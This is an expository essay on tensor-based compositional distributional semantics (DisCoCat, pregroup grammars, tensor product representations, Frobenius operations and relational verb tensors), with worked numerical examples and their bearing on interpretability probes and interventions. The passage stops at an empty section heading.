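# What tensor-based models of sentence meaning teach interpretability

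## Why would word vectors need an algebra?

Compositional distributional semantics is a branch of computational linguistics that combines two older accounts of meaning. In the statistical account, each word is represented as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which the word occurs. In the logical account, grammar assembles the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. From about 2008, researchers looked for ways to assemble sentence meanings using vectors. Some concluded that a noun could be a vector, but a verb had to be a different kind of mathematical object, one that acts on vectors.

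Large language models also compute with vectors, but they had to learn from text whatever rule they use to combine words. Interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, therefore starts with the vectors and tries to find the rule, if there is one. The work on composition offers exact candidates for such a rule, and some experience of how easily a rule can fit the numbers without being the one the model uses.

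### Words as vectors

The distributional hypothesis is that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Frege in Space* (Baroni, Bernardi and Zamparelli, 2014) illustrates it with three nouns and two contexts. Each column below shows how often one noun appears near *runs* and near *barks* in an imaginary text.

| | dog | hyena | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| barks | 5 | 2 | 0 |

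The vector for *dog* is thus (1, 5). We can compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which we calculate by multiplying the matching entries, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For *dog* and *hyena* this gives (1×1 + 5×2) / (√26 × √5), or 0.96. For *dog* and *cat* it gives 0.2. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, so on this evidence a dog is much more like a hyena than like a cat.

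Real systems use hundreds or thousands of contexts and rarely rely on raw counts. A small table in *Evaluating Neural Word Representations in Tensor-Based Compositional Settings* (Milajevs, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2014) unintentionally shows why. In the British National Corpus, *Mary* occurs 0, 10 and 22 times near *philosophy*, *book* and *school*; *John* occurs 4, 60 and 59 times; and *idea* occurs 10, 47 and 39 times. The paper uses these counts to illustrate that *John* is closer to *Mary* than to *idea*, but the cosine similarity is 0.93 for *John* and *Mary* and 0.99 for *John* and *idea*. The usual fix is to use many more contexts and replace each count with a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Another option is to train a small neural network to predict a word's neighbours and keep the vectors it learns.

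### From words to sentences

Counting contexts does not work for sentences, because most sentences occur once or never. A sentence vector therefore has to be built from the vectors of its words. The guiding idea is the principle of compositionality, according to which the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. The principle is usually named after the logician Gottlob Frege, although Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that he never stated it explicitly.

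*Understanding Generalization* (Repplinger, 2017) cites the linguist Barbara Partee's remark that compositionality is almost uncontroversial while it stays informal, but that formalising it takes explicit theories of syntax and meaning and an explicit mapping from one to the other. Similarly, the claim that a neural network is compositional can't be tested until someone specifies the parts, the wholes and the rule that relates them.

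A composition function turns the representations of the parts into a representation of the whole. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, wrote its general form for two words as p = f(u, v, R, K), where u and v are the word vectors, R is the grammatical relation between them and K is any background knowledge. They then held R fixed and dropped K to get two simple models that later work used as baselines. In the additive model, the phrase vector is the sum of the word vectors, u + v, or a weighted sum, αu + βv. In the multiplicative model, it is their entry-by-entry product, u ⊙ v.

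Suppose that *old* has the vector (0, 7). Adding it to *cat* gives (4, 7), which wrongly associates old cats strongly with barking. Multiplying the two gives (0, 0), which removes the association with barking but also the one with running. Mitchell and Lapata found multiplication more appealing on linguistic grounds, because it lets the content of one word pick out what is relevant in the other, but they conceded that multiplying by zero throws information away.

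Neither model registers word order. Give *chase* an invented vector, (3, 2). Then:

dogs + chase + cats = (1 + 3 + 4, 5 + 2 + 0) = (8, 7)

dogs ⊙ chase ⊙ cats = (1×3×4, 5×2×0) = (12, 0)

*Dogs chase cats* and *cats chase dogs* have the same sum and the same product, because neither operation depends on the order of its terms. Weights help only in part. With a weight of 0.6 on the subject and 0.4 on the object, and the verb left out, *dogs chase cats* becomes (2.2, 3) and *cats chase dogs* becomes (2.8, 2). The vectors now differ, but only in how much of each noun they contain, so they don't distinguish a noun that is the subject from one that is just more prominent. In the multiplicative model, weights have no effect on the cosine, because they change only the length of the product.

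Better word vectors do not capture how the words in a sentence are related if the vectors are simply added together. The linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption in interpretability, is that a network encodes an input by adding up one vector for each concept present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum gives *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same encoding. This encoding is a bag of concepts, which records the concepts present but not the relations among them. It lacks binding, the representation of which item fills which role.

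### Tensors on a small scale

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix two, and a third-order tensor three, so that one can picture it as a stack of matrices. The tensor product, written ⊗, builds a larger array by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another:

dog ⊗ cat = (1, 5) ⊗ (4, 0) = the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (20, 0)

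cat ⊗ dog = (4, 0) ⊗ (1, 5) = the matrix with rows (4, 20) and (0, 0)

Order now makes a difference. Tensor contraction works in the opposite direction and sums over a shared index, as in multiplying a matrix by a vector. In a toy example from Baroni and colleagues, the adjective *old* is a matrix, OLD, with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 1), and

OLD × dog = (0.5×1 + 0×5, 0.3×1 + 1×5) = (0.5, 5.3).

An old dog, on these numbers, runs half as much as a dog and barks slightly more.

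The simplest remedy for order-blindness would be to take the tensor product of all the word vectors in order: dogs ⊗ chase ⊗ cats. Reversing the nouns changes the result, but every additional word multiplies the size of the array. With two-entry vectors, *dogs chase cats* takes 8 numbers and *old dogs chase cats* takes 16. With 300-entry vectors, the figures are 27 million and 8.1 billion. A bigger problem than storage is that strings of different lengths can't be compared, because a cosine pairs off matching entries and an array of 8 numbers does not match an array of 16. *Semantic Composition with Quotient Algebras* (Clarke, Lutz and Weir, 2010) raises this objection.

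Clark and Pulman (2007), in *Combining Symbolic and Distributional Models of Meaning*, proposed a version of this product that also includes a vector for each grammatical relation, such as subject or object. They recognised that it could compare only sentences with the same grammatical structure. It could compare *man reads magazine* with *woman browses newspaper*, but not *the dog bit the man* with its passive form.

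Even for sentences with the same structure, comparing tensor products is cruder than it looks. Ganesalingam and Herbelot prove in *Composing distributions* that the cosine of two tensor products is the product of the cosines of the words in matching positions. *Musical friend* and *friendly musician* therefore get a very low similarity score. With a cosine of 0.2 between *dogs* and *cats*, *dogs chase cats* and *cats chase dogs* score 0.2 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.04, close to the score of two unrelated sentences, even though the participants are the same. An adequate representation must distinguish the two sentences while preserving the fact that both concern dogs, cats and chasing.

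### Binding and function application

Two research traditions found ways around the problem. Both use tensors, which makes them easy to confuse, but they use them for different purposes.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wanted to know how a neural network could represent a symbolic structure such as a string or a tree. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, divides the structure into roles, which are positions, and fillers, which are the items that occupy them. Each filler f and each role r has a vector, the tensor product f ⊗ r binds one to the other, and the whole structure is the sum of its bindings. This is a tensor product representation, or TPR. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which would be a third filler in a third role. Then:

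dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 0)

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (0, 5)

The scheme adds the bindings together, so a longer structure needs no larger array as long as it uses the same roles. Nesting roles inside roles does raise the order of the tensor. Contraction recovers the fillers, which is called unbinding. For example, multiplying the matrix for *dogs chase cats* by (1, 0) returns (1, 5), the vector for *dog*.

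In this example, *dog* is visible as the first column of the matrix only because the role vectors are so simple. With (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object, *dogs chase cats* becomes the matrix with rows (5, −3) and (5, 5), and neither noun is visible. Multiplying this matrix by (0.5, 0.5) still returns (1, 5), the vector for *dog*. Unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A network could therefore contain this kind of structure even if it isn't visible in the raw numbers.

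The other tradition comes from formal semantics, in which a verb is a function and its subject and object are the arguments. In a type-driven model, a word's grammatical type determines the shape of its tensor, and the parse determines how the tensors are contracted. Nouns are vectors. An adjective turns a noun into another noun, so it is a matrix, like OLD. A transitive verb needs two nouns to make a sentence, so it is a third-order tensor. The best-known model of this type is DisCoCat, which Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010) presented in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* as a repair of the earlier proposal. DisCoCat maps every sentence, whatever its grammar, to a vector in one shared sentence space, and it needs no vectors for the grammatical relations.

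Suppose an invented tensor CHASE makes the first entry of the sentence vector the subject's *barks* score times the object's *runs* score, and the second entry the subject's *runs* score times the object's *barks* score. Contracting CHASE with the object *cats* gives the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0), which represents the verb phrase *chase cats*. Multiplying this matrix by *dogs* gives (20, 0), the vector for *dogs chase cats*. For the reverse sentence, *chase dogs* is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (5, 0), and multiplying it by *cats* gives (0, 20). The tensor's shape alone does not guarantee this difference, because if the numbers in CHASE were symmetric between subject and object, the two sentences would again have the same vector.

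Replacing *dogs* with *hyenas* as the subject changes the noun vector by (0, −3). In a TPR, this changes the sentence representation by (0, −3) ⊗ subject, whatever the object is. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) use this property to derive the additive analogies that researchers find in network representations, where the same substitution produces roughly the same shift in different sentences. Under CHASE, however, the shift depends on the object, and is (−12, 0) for *cats* and (−3, 0) for *dogs*.

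They also differ in whether the words can be recovered. Unbinding returns the words of a TPR, but the type-driven vector (20, 0) could have come from 5 × 4 or from 10 × 2. A type-driven sentence vector can therefore be the correct result of composing its parts even when those parts can't be recovered from it.

Baroni and colleagues observe that the multiplicative model is a special case of a matrix acting on a vector. If we put the entries of *old*, 0 and 7, on the diagonal of a matrix with zeros elsewhere and multiply it by *dog*, we get (0, 35), which is also old ⊙ dog. So someone who finds a matrix that maps nouns to phrases may have found only entry-by-entry multiplication.

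### Presence, form and use

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector called a hidden state. Nobody specified what these vectors should encode, so researchers have to find out, mostly with probes and causal interventions.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property, such as which noun is the subject, from a model's hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, cautions that an accurate probe does not show that the model depends on the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, because much of it can come from the probe's own capacity to learn. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State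 Equivalence* (2026) recounts a result of Voita and Titov in which probes at one layer reached 97.5% accuracy on a real task and 91.9% on a control task with arbitrary labels.

A causal intervention edits a hidden state during a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. The edit may delete a property, and a sensible control is then to delete the same number of random directions. The edit may also substitute one value for another. For example, the 2026 paper *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* describes edits within a small subspace of the hidden states that switch which attribute a model assigns to an entity.

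These tools bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network has just read *dogs chase cats*. The weakest claim, presence, is that its hidden state contains the information that the dogs are doing the chasing. A probe with proper controls can support this claim. But a network with no composition rule, which stored an unrelated, arbitrary vector for each sentence, could also pass a sufficiently powerful probe on those sentences.

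A claim about form is more specific, for example that the state is a sum of filler ⊗ role bindings, perhaps after a linear transformation. Zhang and McCoy distinguish which concepts a model encodes from what structure encodes them. We can test a claim about form by using the formula to build vectors for new combinations of words and comparing them with the network's own vectors. Even if they match closely, later layers may rely on the small remainder that the formula misses.

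The strongest claim is that the network uses the information in that form. One test is to replace the binding of *dogs* to the subject role with that of *hyenas* and leave everything else alone. If the network composes by summing bindings, the same edit should work whether the hyenas are chasing cats or dogs, but if it composes as CHASE does, the edit has to change with the object. Swapping the entire hidden state for one from another sentence would not establish the claim, because the output would change however the state was organised.

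## How does a grammar decide how the tensors combine?

To compute a sentence vector, DisCoCat first uses a grammar to determine how the types of the words combine into the type of a sentence, then combines the words' tensors in the same pattern. Coecke and colleagues took their grammar from the mathematician Joachim Lambek, who in 1999 simplified his 1958 grammatical calculus into an algebra he called a pregroup.

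### Types that cancel

A pregroup grammar starts from a few basic types. Simple sentences need only two, n for a noun and s for a sentence. Each basic type has two adjoints, which mark something missing. The right adjoint nʳ marks a missing noun on the left, and the left adjoint nˡ marks a missing noun on the right. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ because it combines with a noun on each side to form a sentence. An intransitive verb has the type nʳ s. An adjective has the type n nˡ because it combines with a noun on its right to form a noun.

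Neighbouring types cancel when a marker meets what it lacks, so n nʳ disappears and so does nˡ n. For *dogs chase cats* this gives:

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

A string of words is a sentence if its types reduce to s. *Chase dogs cats* has the types (nʳ s nˡ) n n, which reduce only to nʳ s n, since nʳ cancels only with a noun on its left. The order of the cancellations doesn't affect the result, but which types are paired to cancel can. If *and* has the type nʳ n nˡ, then *old dogs and cats* reduces to n in two ways, with *old* applying only to the dogs in one and to both the dogs and the cats in the other. The phrase therefore has two structures and, in DisCoCat, two vectors.

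A realistic grammar needs many more basic types. *Pregroup Grammars, their Syntax and Semantics* (Sadrzadeh, 2021) works through Lambek's types for a fragment of English. These include separate types for third-person subjects, direct objects, infinitives, and sentences in the present and past tense. Lambek found them by trial and error and expected to change them if new evidence required it. The grammar in a DisCoCat model is therefore a hypothesis about the language that linguists write by hand.

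### From types to tensors

We turn types into tensors by choosing one vector space, N, for nouns and another, S, for sentences. A compound type becomes the tensor product of the spaces for its parts. A transitive verb is therefore a tensor in N ⊗ S ⊗ N, with one index for the subject, one for the sentence and one for the object. Each cancellation becomes an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

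A string diagram shows the whole calculation at once:

```
dogs       chase       cats
 n      nʳ   s   nˡ     n
 └──────┘    │    └─────┘
             s
```

Every line, or wire, stands for an index. A curved wire, which the literature calls a cup, stands for a contraction of the two indices it joins. The wire that runs straight down is the index left at the end, and it carries the sentence vector. Written out, entry t of that vector is

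sentence_t = Σ_{i,j} subject_i × verb_{itj} × object_j

where the sum runs over all the entries i of the subject and j of the object.

The cups form a linear map, which Coecke and colleagues describe as a matrix. If nouns have two entries and sentences have one, the matrix is a single row of 16 numbers. Four of them are 1, marking the products in which each noun's index matches the corresponding index of the verb, and the rest are 0. Real programs don't need this matrix, because the formula gives the same answer with far less work, but it shows how little the grammar contributes to the numbers. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) says more generally that the grammar rules in DisCoCat guide how word meanings combine but add no computation of their own. The wiring also doesn't depend on vocabulary, as *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) stresses, so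 *dogs chase cats* and *committees approve budgets* have the same diagram.

### A worked example

Let *dogs* be (1, 0) and *cats* be (0, 1), so that each noun has a dimension to itself, and let the sentence space have one dimension, so that a sentence is a single number. The index t then has only one value, and CHASE shrinks to a 2×2 matrix. Its rows correspond to subjects and its columns to objects:

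| | object: dogs | object: cats |
|---|---|---|
| subject: dogs | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| subject: cats | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The formula gives:

dogs chase cats = (1×0.3×0) + (1×0.9×1) + (0×0.2×0) + (0×0.1×1) = 0.9

cats chase dogs = (0×0.3×1) + (0×0.9×0) + (1×0.2×1) + (1×0.1×0) = 0.2

We can read these numbers as degrees of plausibility. Both cases use the same pattern of connections between tensors, but the nouns are contracted with different indices of the verb.

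With nouns this simple, applying the formula only means looking up an entry in a table. Coecke and colleagues use such a table to connect their model with formal semantics. In their example, each man and each woman has a separate dimension, and the matrix for *likes* has a 1 for every pair in which the man likes the woman and a 0 for every other pair. The formula therefore gives *John likes Mary* the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If all numbers are also restricted to 0 and 1, and "or" and "and" replace addition and multiplication, the model becomes a version of the logician Richard Montague's truth-based semantics.

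Vectors also handle intermediate cases without new entries in the matrix. Suppose that *hyenas* has the vector (0.8, 0.2), which makes hyenas mostly like dogs. *Hyenas chase cats* then scores 0.8×0.9 + 0.2×0.1 = 0.74, and *cats chase hyenas* scores 0.2×0.8 + 0.1×0.2 = 0.18.

However, a one-dimensional sentence space is too small for comparing meanings. The cosine between any two positive numbers is 1, so *dogs chase cats* and *cats chase dogs* would have the same direction despite their different scores.

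### What the category theory contributes

Coecke and colleagues justify moving from grammar to tensors by observing that pregroups and vector spaces both form compact closed categories. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and the arrows can be chained together. In a pregroup, the objects are types and the arrows are reductions, while in the category of vector spaces, the objects are spaces and the arrows are linear maps.

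Both are also compact closed. This means we can place objects side by side, as we do with types in a sentence or spaces in a tensor product, and each object has a left and a right adjoint. One arrow cancels an object against its adjoint, and another creates such a pair from nothing. In a diagram, the cancelling arrow is a cup and the creating arrow is an upside-down cup, or cap. If a wire runs through a cap and then a cup, we can pull it straight without changing the result.

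Each piece of the grammar has a counterpart among vector spaces, so we can translate a grammatical reduction piece by piece into a linear map. The map takes the word tensors as input and returns a vector in the sentence space. This works for a reduction of any length, so we don't need a new composition rule for each sentence pattern. If we can deform one diagram into another, both represent the same calculation, which often saves pages of algebra.

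The original paper connected grammar to vector spaces by pairing every vector space with a grammatical type. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, objects that this also allows countless pairings that have nothing to do with language. A functor, which maps one category to another while preserving its structure, avoids these extra pairings by sending n to N, s to S and each reduction to a single linear map.

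The translation loses the distinction between left and right adjoints. For vector spaces with a fixed set of axes, both adjoints are the same as the original space, so nˡ and nʳ both become N. Vector spaces alone would therefore allow a noun to attach to a verb from either side. Word order still matters only because the grammar has already determined which noun connects to which index.

Caps are useful when other words come between a verb and its subject. In *John does not like Mary*, they carry the subject past *does not* to *like*. Coecke and colleagues build *does* entirely from caps, so it passes information along unchanged. They build *not* the same way, but with a matrix on the sentence wire that swaps true and false. Pulling the wires straight leaves the diagram for *John likes Mary* with this swap at the end.

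The paper also includes a graded version, where *likes* is three quarters *loves* and one quarter *hates*. If John loves Mary and does not hate her, *John likes Mary* is 0.75 true and 0.25 false, and its negation is 0.25 true and 0.75 false. The paper gives the similarity between the sentence and its negation as 3/8, but their cosine, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, is 0.6. Negation here swaps the two values, which makes sense only in two dimensions, and the paper leaves negation in larger sentence spaces to future work. It also leaves *and* and *or* to future work, because adding and multiplying vectors does not obey the logical laws those words follow.

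Category theory guarantees that the translation works, but the calculation doesn't require it. Sadrzadeh sets out the same kind of semantics using only the algebra of tensors. The guarantee is also a purely mathematical one, showing only that a grammar can consistently determine how tensors combine. Whether meanings in people or neural networks actually combine this way remains an open question.

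### Other grammars

Pregroups were convenient because they match vector spaces closely, but other grammars also work. *Lambek vs. Lambek* (Coecke, Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh, 2013) repeats the construction with Lambek's original calculus, in which a verb's type is explicitly a function type. For *men kill dogs* and *men kill cute dogs*, this produces the same vectors as pregroups.

The two versions apply negation at different points. For *men do not kill dogs*, the pregroup version combines the verb with its subject and object and then negates the sentence. The version based on the older calculus combines *kill* with *dogs*, negates the resulting verb phrase and then applies it to *men*. The two vectors agree if *not* acts only on the sentence space, as when it swaps true and false, but in general they can differ. Both rules fit simple affirmative sentences perfectly, so testing only on those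 sentences could not show which rule a system was using.

Another alternative, combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), solved a practical problem. *A CCG-Based Version of the DisCoCat Framework* (Yeung and Kartsaklis, 2021) points out that eleven years after the founding paper, pregroup grammars still had no robust parser. Experimenters had used small sets of sentences that followed one fixed pattern, such as subject–verb–object, and had supplied the structure by hand. Pregroups also have the same expressive power as context-free grammars, which cannot describe certain constructions in Dutch and Swiss German where verbs and their arguments interlock.

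Yeung and Kartsaklis use combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which can describe such constructions and has good parsers. CCG writes the type of a transitive verb as (S\NP)/NP, meaning that the verb takes a noun phrase (NP) on the right and then another on the left to give a sentence (S). Some CCG rules change the order of words, which appears in a string diagram as crossing wires. Yeung and Kartsaklis used an ordinary CCG parser to convert every sentence of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into a DisCoCat diagram.

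Later work extended the diagrams to whole texts, but researchers still use the original construction, especially on quantum computers, where tensors and cups have direct physical counterparts. *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) applies it to captions that describe spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another. *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (2026) explains that on such a computer each cup becomes a measurement with only one acceptable outcome, so every additional cup lowers the chance that a run succeeds. That paper models molecules, with atoms as the "words" and chemical bonds as the cups. Contracting tensors along a diagram is therefore a general way of computing with structured objects, and finding that a system does so would not by itself show that the diagram is grammatical.

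### Words without a useful vector

The word *that* occurs near almost every noun and verb, so counting its neighbours reveals little about its meaning. Sadrzadeh, Clark and Coecke (2014), in *The Frobenius anatomy of word meanings I*, construct relative pronouns without any counts, using operations from what mathematicians call a Frobenius algebra. On vectors with two entries, the main operations are:

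- copying, which turns (a, b) into the matrix with rows (a, 0) and (0, b);
- merging, which turns the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) into its diagonal, (a, d);
- discarding, which turns (a, b) into the single number a + b.

Merging the tensor product of two vectors gives their entry-by-entry product, because the diagonal of v ⊗ w is v ⊙ w.

As the subject of a relative clause, *that* or *who* has the type nʳ n sˡ n. It takes a noun on its left and a verb phrase on its right, and returns a noun. In terms of wires, it passes the noun to the verb as its subject, discards the sentence that results, and merges what the verb phrase requires of its subject with the noun itself. Once we straighten the wires, the formula is short:

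men who like Mary = men ⊙ (LIKE × Mary)

We can try this with the matrix for CHASE and the vector (1, 1) for the noun *animals*. Multiplying CHASE by *cats* gives (0.9, 0.1), so *animals that chase cats* is (1, 1) ⊙ (0.9, 0.1) = (0.9, 0.1), which is nearly the vector for *dogs*. In *animals that cats chase*, *cats* is the subject, and the result is (0.2, 0.1). If all the entries are 0 or 1, the formula picks out exactly the animals that chase cats, as in formal semantics.

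The multiplicative model thus reappears as part of a larger rule, in which the grammar allows multiplication only where two descriptions apply to the same thing.

*The Frobenius anatomy of word meanings II* (Sadrzadeh, Clark and Coecke, 2014) treats *whose* in the same way. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (Kartsaklis, 2014) extends the method to prepositions and conjunctions, which most earlier models left out, and uses it to build the tensors of verbs.

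Unlike contraction, these operations depend on the choice of axes. On the present axes, *dogs* ⊙ *cats* is (0, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the nouns become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their entry-by-entry product becomes (−0.5, 0.5). We could rewrite CHASE for the rotated axes so that every sentence kept its score. For vectors that count contexts, the choice of axes is natural because each axis is a context. The axes of a network's hidden states need not mean anything individually, so anyone looking for this kind of merging in a network would first have to find the right axes.

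### Using a word twice

Contraction is linear in each word. If a noun's vector is a weighted sum of two other nouns' vectors, the sentence's vector is the same weighted sum of the vectors of the two corresponding sentences. This is why *hyenas chase cats* had to score 0.74, which is 0.8 times the score of *dogs chase cats* plus 0.2 times the score of *cats chase cats*. Contraction is not linear in all the words together, since doubling both noun vectors multiplies the result by four.

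Linearity becomes a problem when a sentence uses one word's meaning twice. In *hyenas chase themselves*, the hyenas are both subject and object. No linear map can fill both positions by copying whatever vector v it is given. Doubling v must double a linear map's output, but it makes the pair of copies, v ⊗ v, four times as large.

Frobenius copying is linear, but what it produces is a diagonal matrix and not two independent vectors. Wijnholds and Sadrzadeh (2018), in *Classical Copying versus Quantum Entanglement in Natural Language*, show the difference with *Alice loves herself*. In our example, true copying uses all four entries of CHASE:

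0.8×0.3×0.8 + 0.8×0.9×0.2 + 0.2×0.2×0.8 + 0.2×0.1×0.2 = 0.372

Frobenius copying uses only the diagonal:

0.8×0.3 + 0.2×0.1 = 0.26

For *dogs chase themselves*, both methods give 0.3. They agree when each noun has its own dimension, as in the truth-based examples, but give different results for the mixed vectors that real text produces.

The same difficulty affects whole verb phrases. In *Alice drinks and Bob does too*, the verb *drinks* appears once but applies to both Alice and Bob. Linguists call this ellipsis. Pronouns complicate it further. *A Compositional Vector Space Model of Ellipsis and Anaphora* (Wijnholds, 2020) gives the example *Hannah sings her song and Ben does too*, in which Ben may be singing Hannah's song or his own.

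Wijnholds and Sadrzadeh respond by changing the grammar to allow controlled copying. A grammar that allowed any word to be copied would accept many strings that are not sentences, so theirs allows only material with a special label to be copied and moved to where *does too* requires it. The grammar also explains the ambiguity. Ben sings Hannah's song if we work out whose song it is before copying the verb phrase, and his own if we copy first and work it out separately in each half.

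A tensor model still has to carry out the copying, and Wijnholds and Sadrzadeh develop two ways to do this. One keeps every step linear and uses Frobenius copying, with the approximation described above. In the other, the grammar first produces a formula in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which a variable may occur more than once, and the model then replaces the variables with vectors and tensors. This allows true copying, but the grammatical reduction no longer corresponds directly to a linear map.

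Quantifiers, such as *every* and *some*, raise a similar issue. *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) shows that tensors can reproduce the part of predicate logic that has no quantifiers, but his version with quantifiers needs a few non-linear operations.

In each of these extensions, the grammar still determines which meanings combine, so I think the idea that grammar guides composition still holds.

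They do weaken one possible test, because a network that failed to behave linearly on *hyenas chase themselves* might have no grammatical rule, or might have one that includes true copying.

### What the grammar leaves open

The grammar determines the tensors' shapes and how they connect, but not the numbers inside them or what the entries of a sentence vector stand for. Kartsaklis writes that the framework "stays abstract to a large extent", and Wijnholds notes that type-driven models don't specify what the functions for individual words should do.

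A verb's tensor can have the correct shape and be connected correctly to its subject and object without relating the two. Suppose the tensor is a tensor product of three vectors, a ⊗ m ⊗ b. The formula then scales m by the product of two inner products, the subject's with a and the object's with b. Every sentence with that verb therefore lies along the same line, and the nouns affect only the vector's length and perhaps its sign.

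The choice of sentence space matters just as much. One number can represent truth or plausibility, and two can represent true and false separately, but neither represents what a sentence is about. In *Lambek vs. Lambek*, Coecke and colleagues describe a much larger space made of three blocks: N for intransitive sentences, N ⊗ N for transitive sentences, and N ⊗ N ⊗ N for sentences with two objects. All sentences have vectors in this space, but *dogs bark* and *dogs chase cats* have their non-zero entries in different blocks, so their cosine is always 0. This space therefore loses much of DisCoCat's ability to compare sentences with different structures.

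The freedom to choose the numbers also limits what a good fit can prove. In the worked example, two nouns can form four sentences with *chase*, and the matrix has four entries, so it could have reproduced any four scores. With 300-entry noun vectors, 300 linearly independent nouns can form 90,000 subject–object pairs, and a single verb tensor can match any sentence vectors for those pairs, even random ones. The theory makes predictions only when there are more nouns than dimensions. Adding *hyenas* to the example creates five new sentences but no new entries in CHASE, so if the noun's vector comes from elsewhere, the existing numbers determine all five scores, and those scores could be wrong.

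## Where did the numbers in the tensors come from?

Grammar fixes the shape of a verb's tensor but not the numbers in it. If nouns and sentences both have 300 entries, a transitive verb needs 300 × 300 × 300 numbers, or 27 million. A verb with two objects, such as *give*, needs 8.1 billion. At eight bytes per number, that is about 65 gigabytes for a single word, as *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) points out. Even with 50-entry vectors, a word that takes several arguments can need 312.5 million numbers (50 to the fifth power), according to *Distributed Representations for Compositional Semantics* (2014). The first large experiments gave nouns 2,000 entries, and at that size a transitive verb would need 8 billion numbers.

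Evidence is also scarce. Each known sentence vector gives only 300 equations about its verb, so determining all 27 million numbers in the verb's tensor would take 90,000 sentences with suitably varied nouns. Every practical model therefore kept only part of the theory.

### Adding up subjects and objects

The obvious way to fill in *chase* is to count how often dogs chase cats in a corpus, how often cats chase mice, and so on. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, rejected this because a corpus containing *the hound hunted the wild cat* would then reveal nothing about dogs and cats. They used the nouns' vectors instead, which already record the contexts in which each noun occurs. In their relational model, the verb's matrix is the sum of subject ⊗ object over every use of the verb:

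VERB = subject₁ ⊗ object₁ + subject₂ ⊗ object₂ + …

Their example is a corpus in which *show* occurs twice, in *table show result*, and *map show location*. The nouns have these weights for four contexts:

| | table | map | result | location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7 | 5.9 |
| room | 27 | 7.4 | 0.99 | 7.3 |
| scientific | 0 | 5.4 | 13 | 6.1 |
| elect | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |

The entry of SHOW that pairs *far* with *far* is 6.6 × 7 from the first sentence plus 5.6 × 5.9 from the second, or 79.24. The whole matrix, rounded to whole numbers and with two misprints in the published version corrected, has rows for the subject's contexts and columns for the object's:

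| | object: far | object: room | object: scientific | object: elect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject: far | 79 | 47 | 120 | 28 |
| subject: room | 233 | 81 | 396 | 113 |
| subject: scientific | 32 | 39 | 33 | 0 |
| subject: elect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest entry pairs subjects found near *room* with objects found near *scientific*, mostly because of the table and the result.

To compose a sentence, the model multiplies this matrix entry by entry with the tensor product of the new subject and object:

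sentence = VERB ⊙ (subject ⊗ object)

In *master show dog*, *master* has a weight of 4.3 for *far* and *dog* has 5.5, so the far–far entry is 79.24 × 4.3 × 5.5, or about 1,874. The *scientific* and *elect* columns contain only zeros because *dog* has no weight for either context.

This respects word order and keeps the idea that a verb relates two arguments, but it gives up most of the verb's freedom to determine what the sentence means. The sentence is now a matrix in N ⊗ N, so a verb tensor of the shape the theory requires would have four indices and, with 2,000-entry noun vectors, 16 trillion entries. *Concrete Models and Empirical Evaluations for the Categorical Compositional Distributional Model* (Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh, 2015) reduces this to 4 million by assuming that each pair of subject and object properties affects only the sentence entry that stands for that pair, which makes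 all the other entries in the verb tensor zero. As a result, the verb can strengthen or weaken a pairing but can't turn it into anything else. Even if being chased frightens cats, the verb "chase" can't add fear to the sentence unless the nouns' vectors already contain it.

In this model, sentences also no longer share a single space. An intransitive verb has only one argument, so its representation is the sum of its subjects' vectors, and the sentence's representation is that sum multiplied entry by entry with the new subject's vector. *Kids sing* therefore has 2,000 entries and *kids sing songs* has 4 million, so we can't take a cosine between them. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh admit in the 2015 paper that this loses one of the framework's most appealing features. They accepted the loss because their experiments compared only sentences of the same kind.

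Adjectives work like intransitive verbs. The vector for *angry* is the sum of the vectors of all the nouns it modifies in the corpus, and *angry dog* is angry ⊙ dog. This is the multiplicative model with a different source for the adjective's vector. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh also tried multiplying the examples instead of adding them, but noun vectors contain so many zeros that most verb matrices ended up with nothing but zeros.

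### Using the verb's own vector

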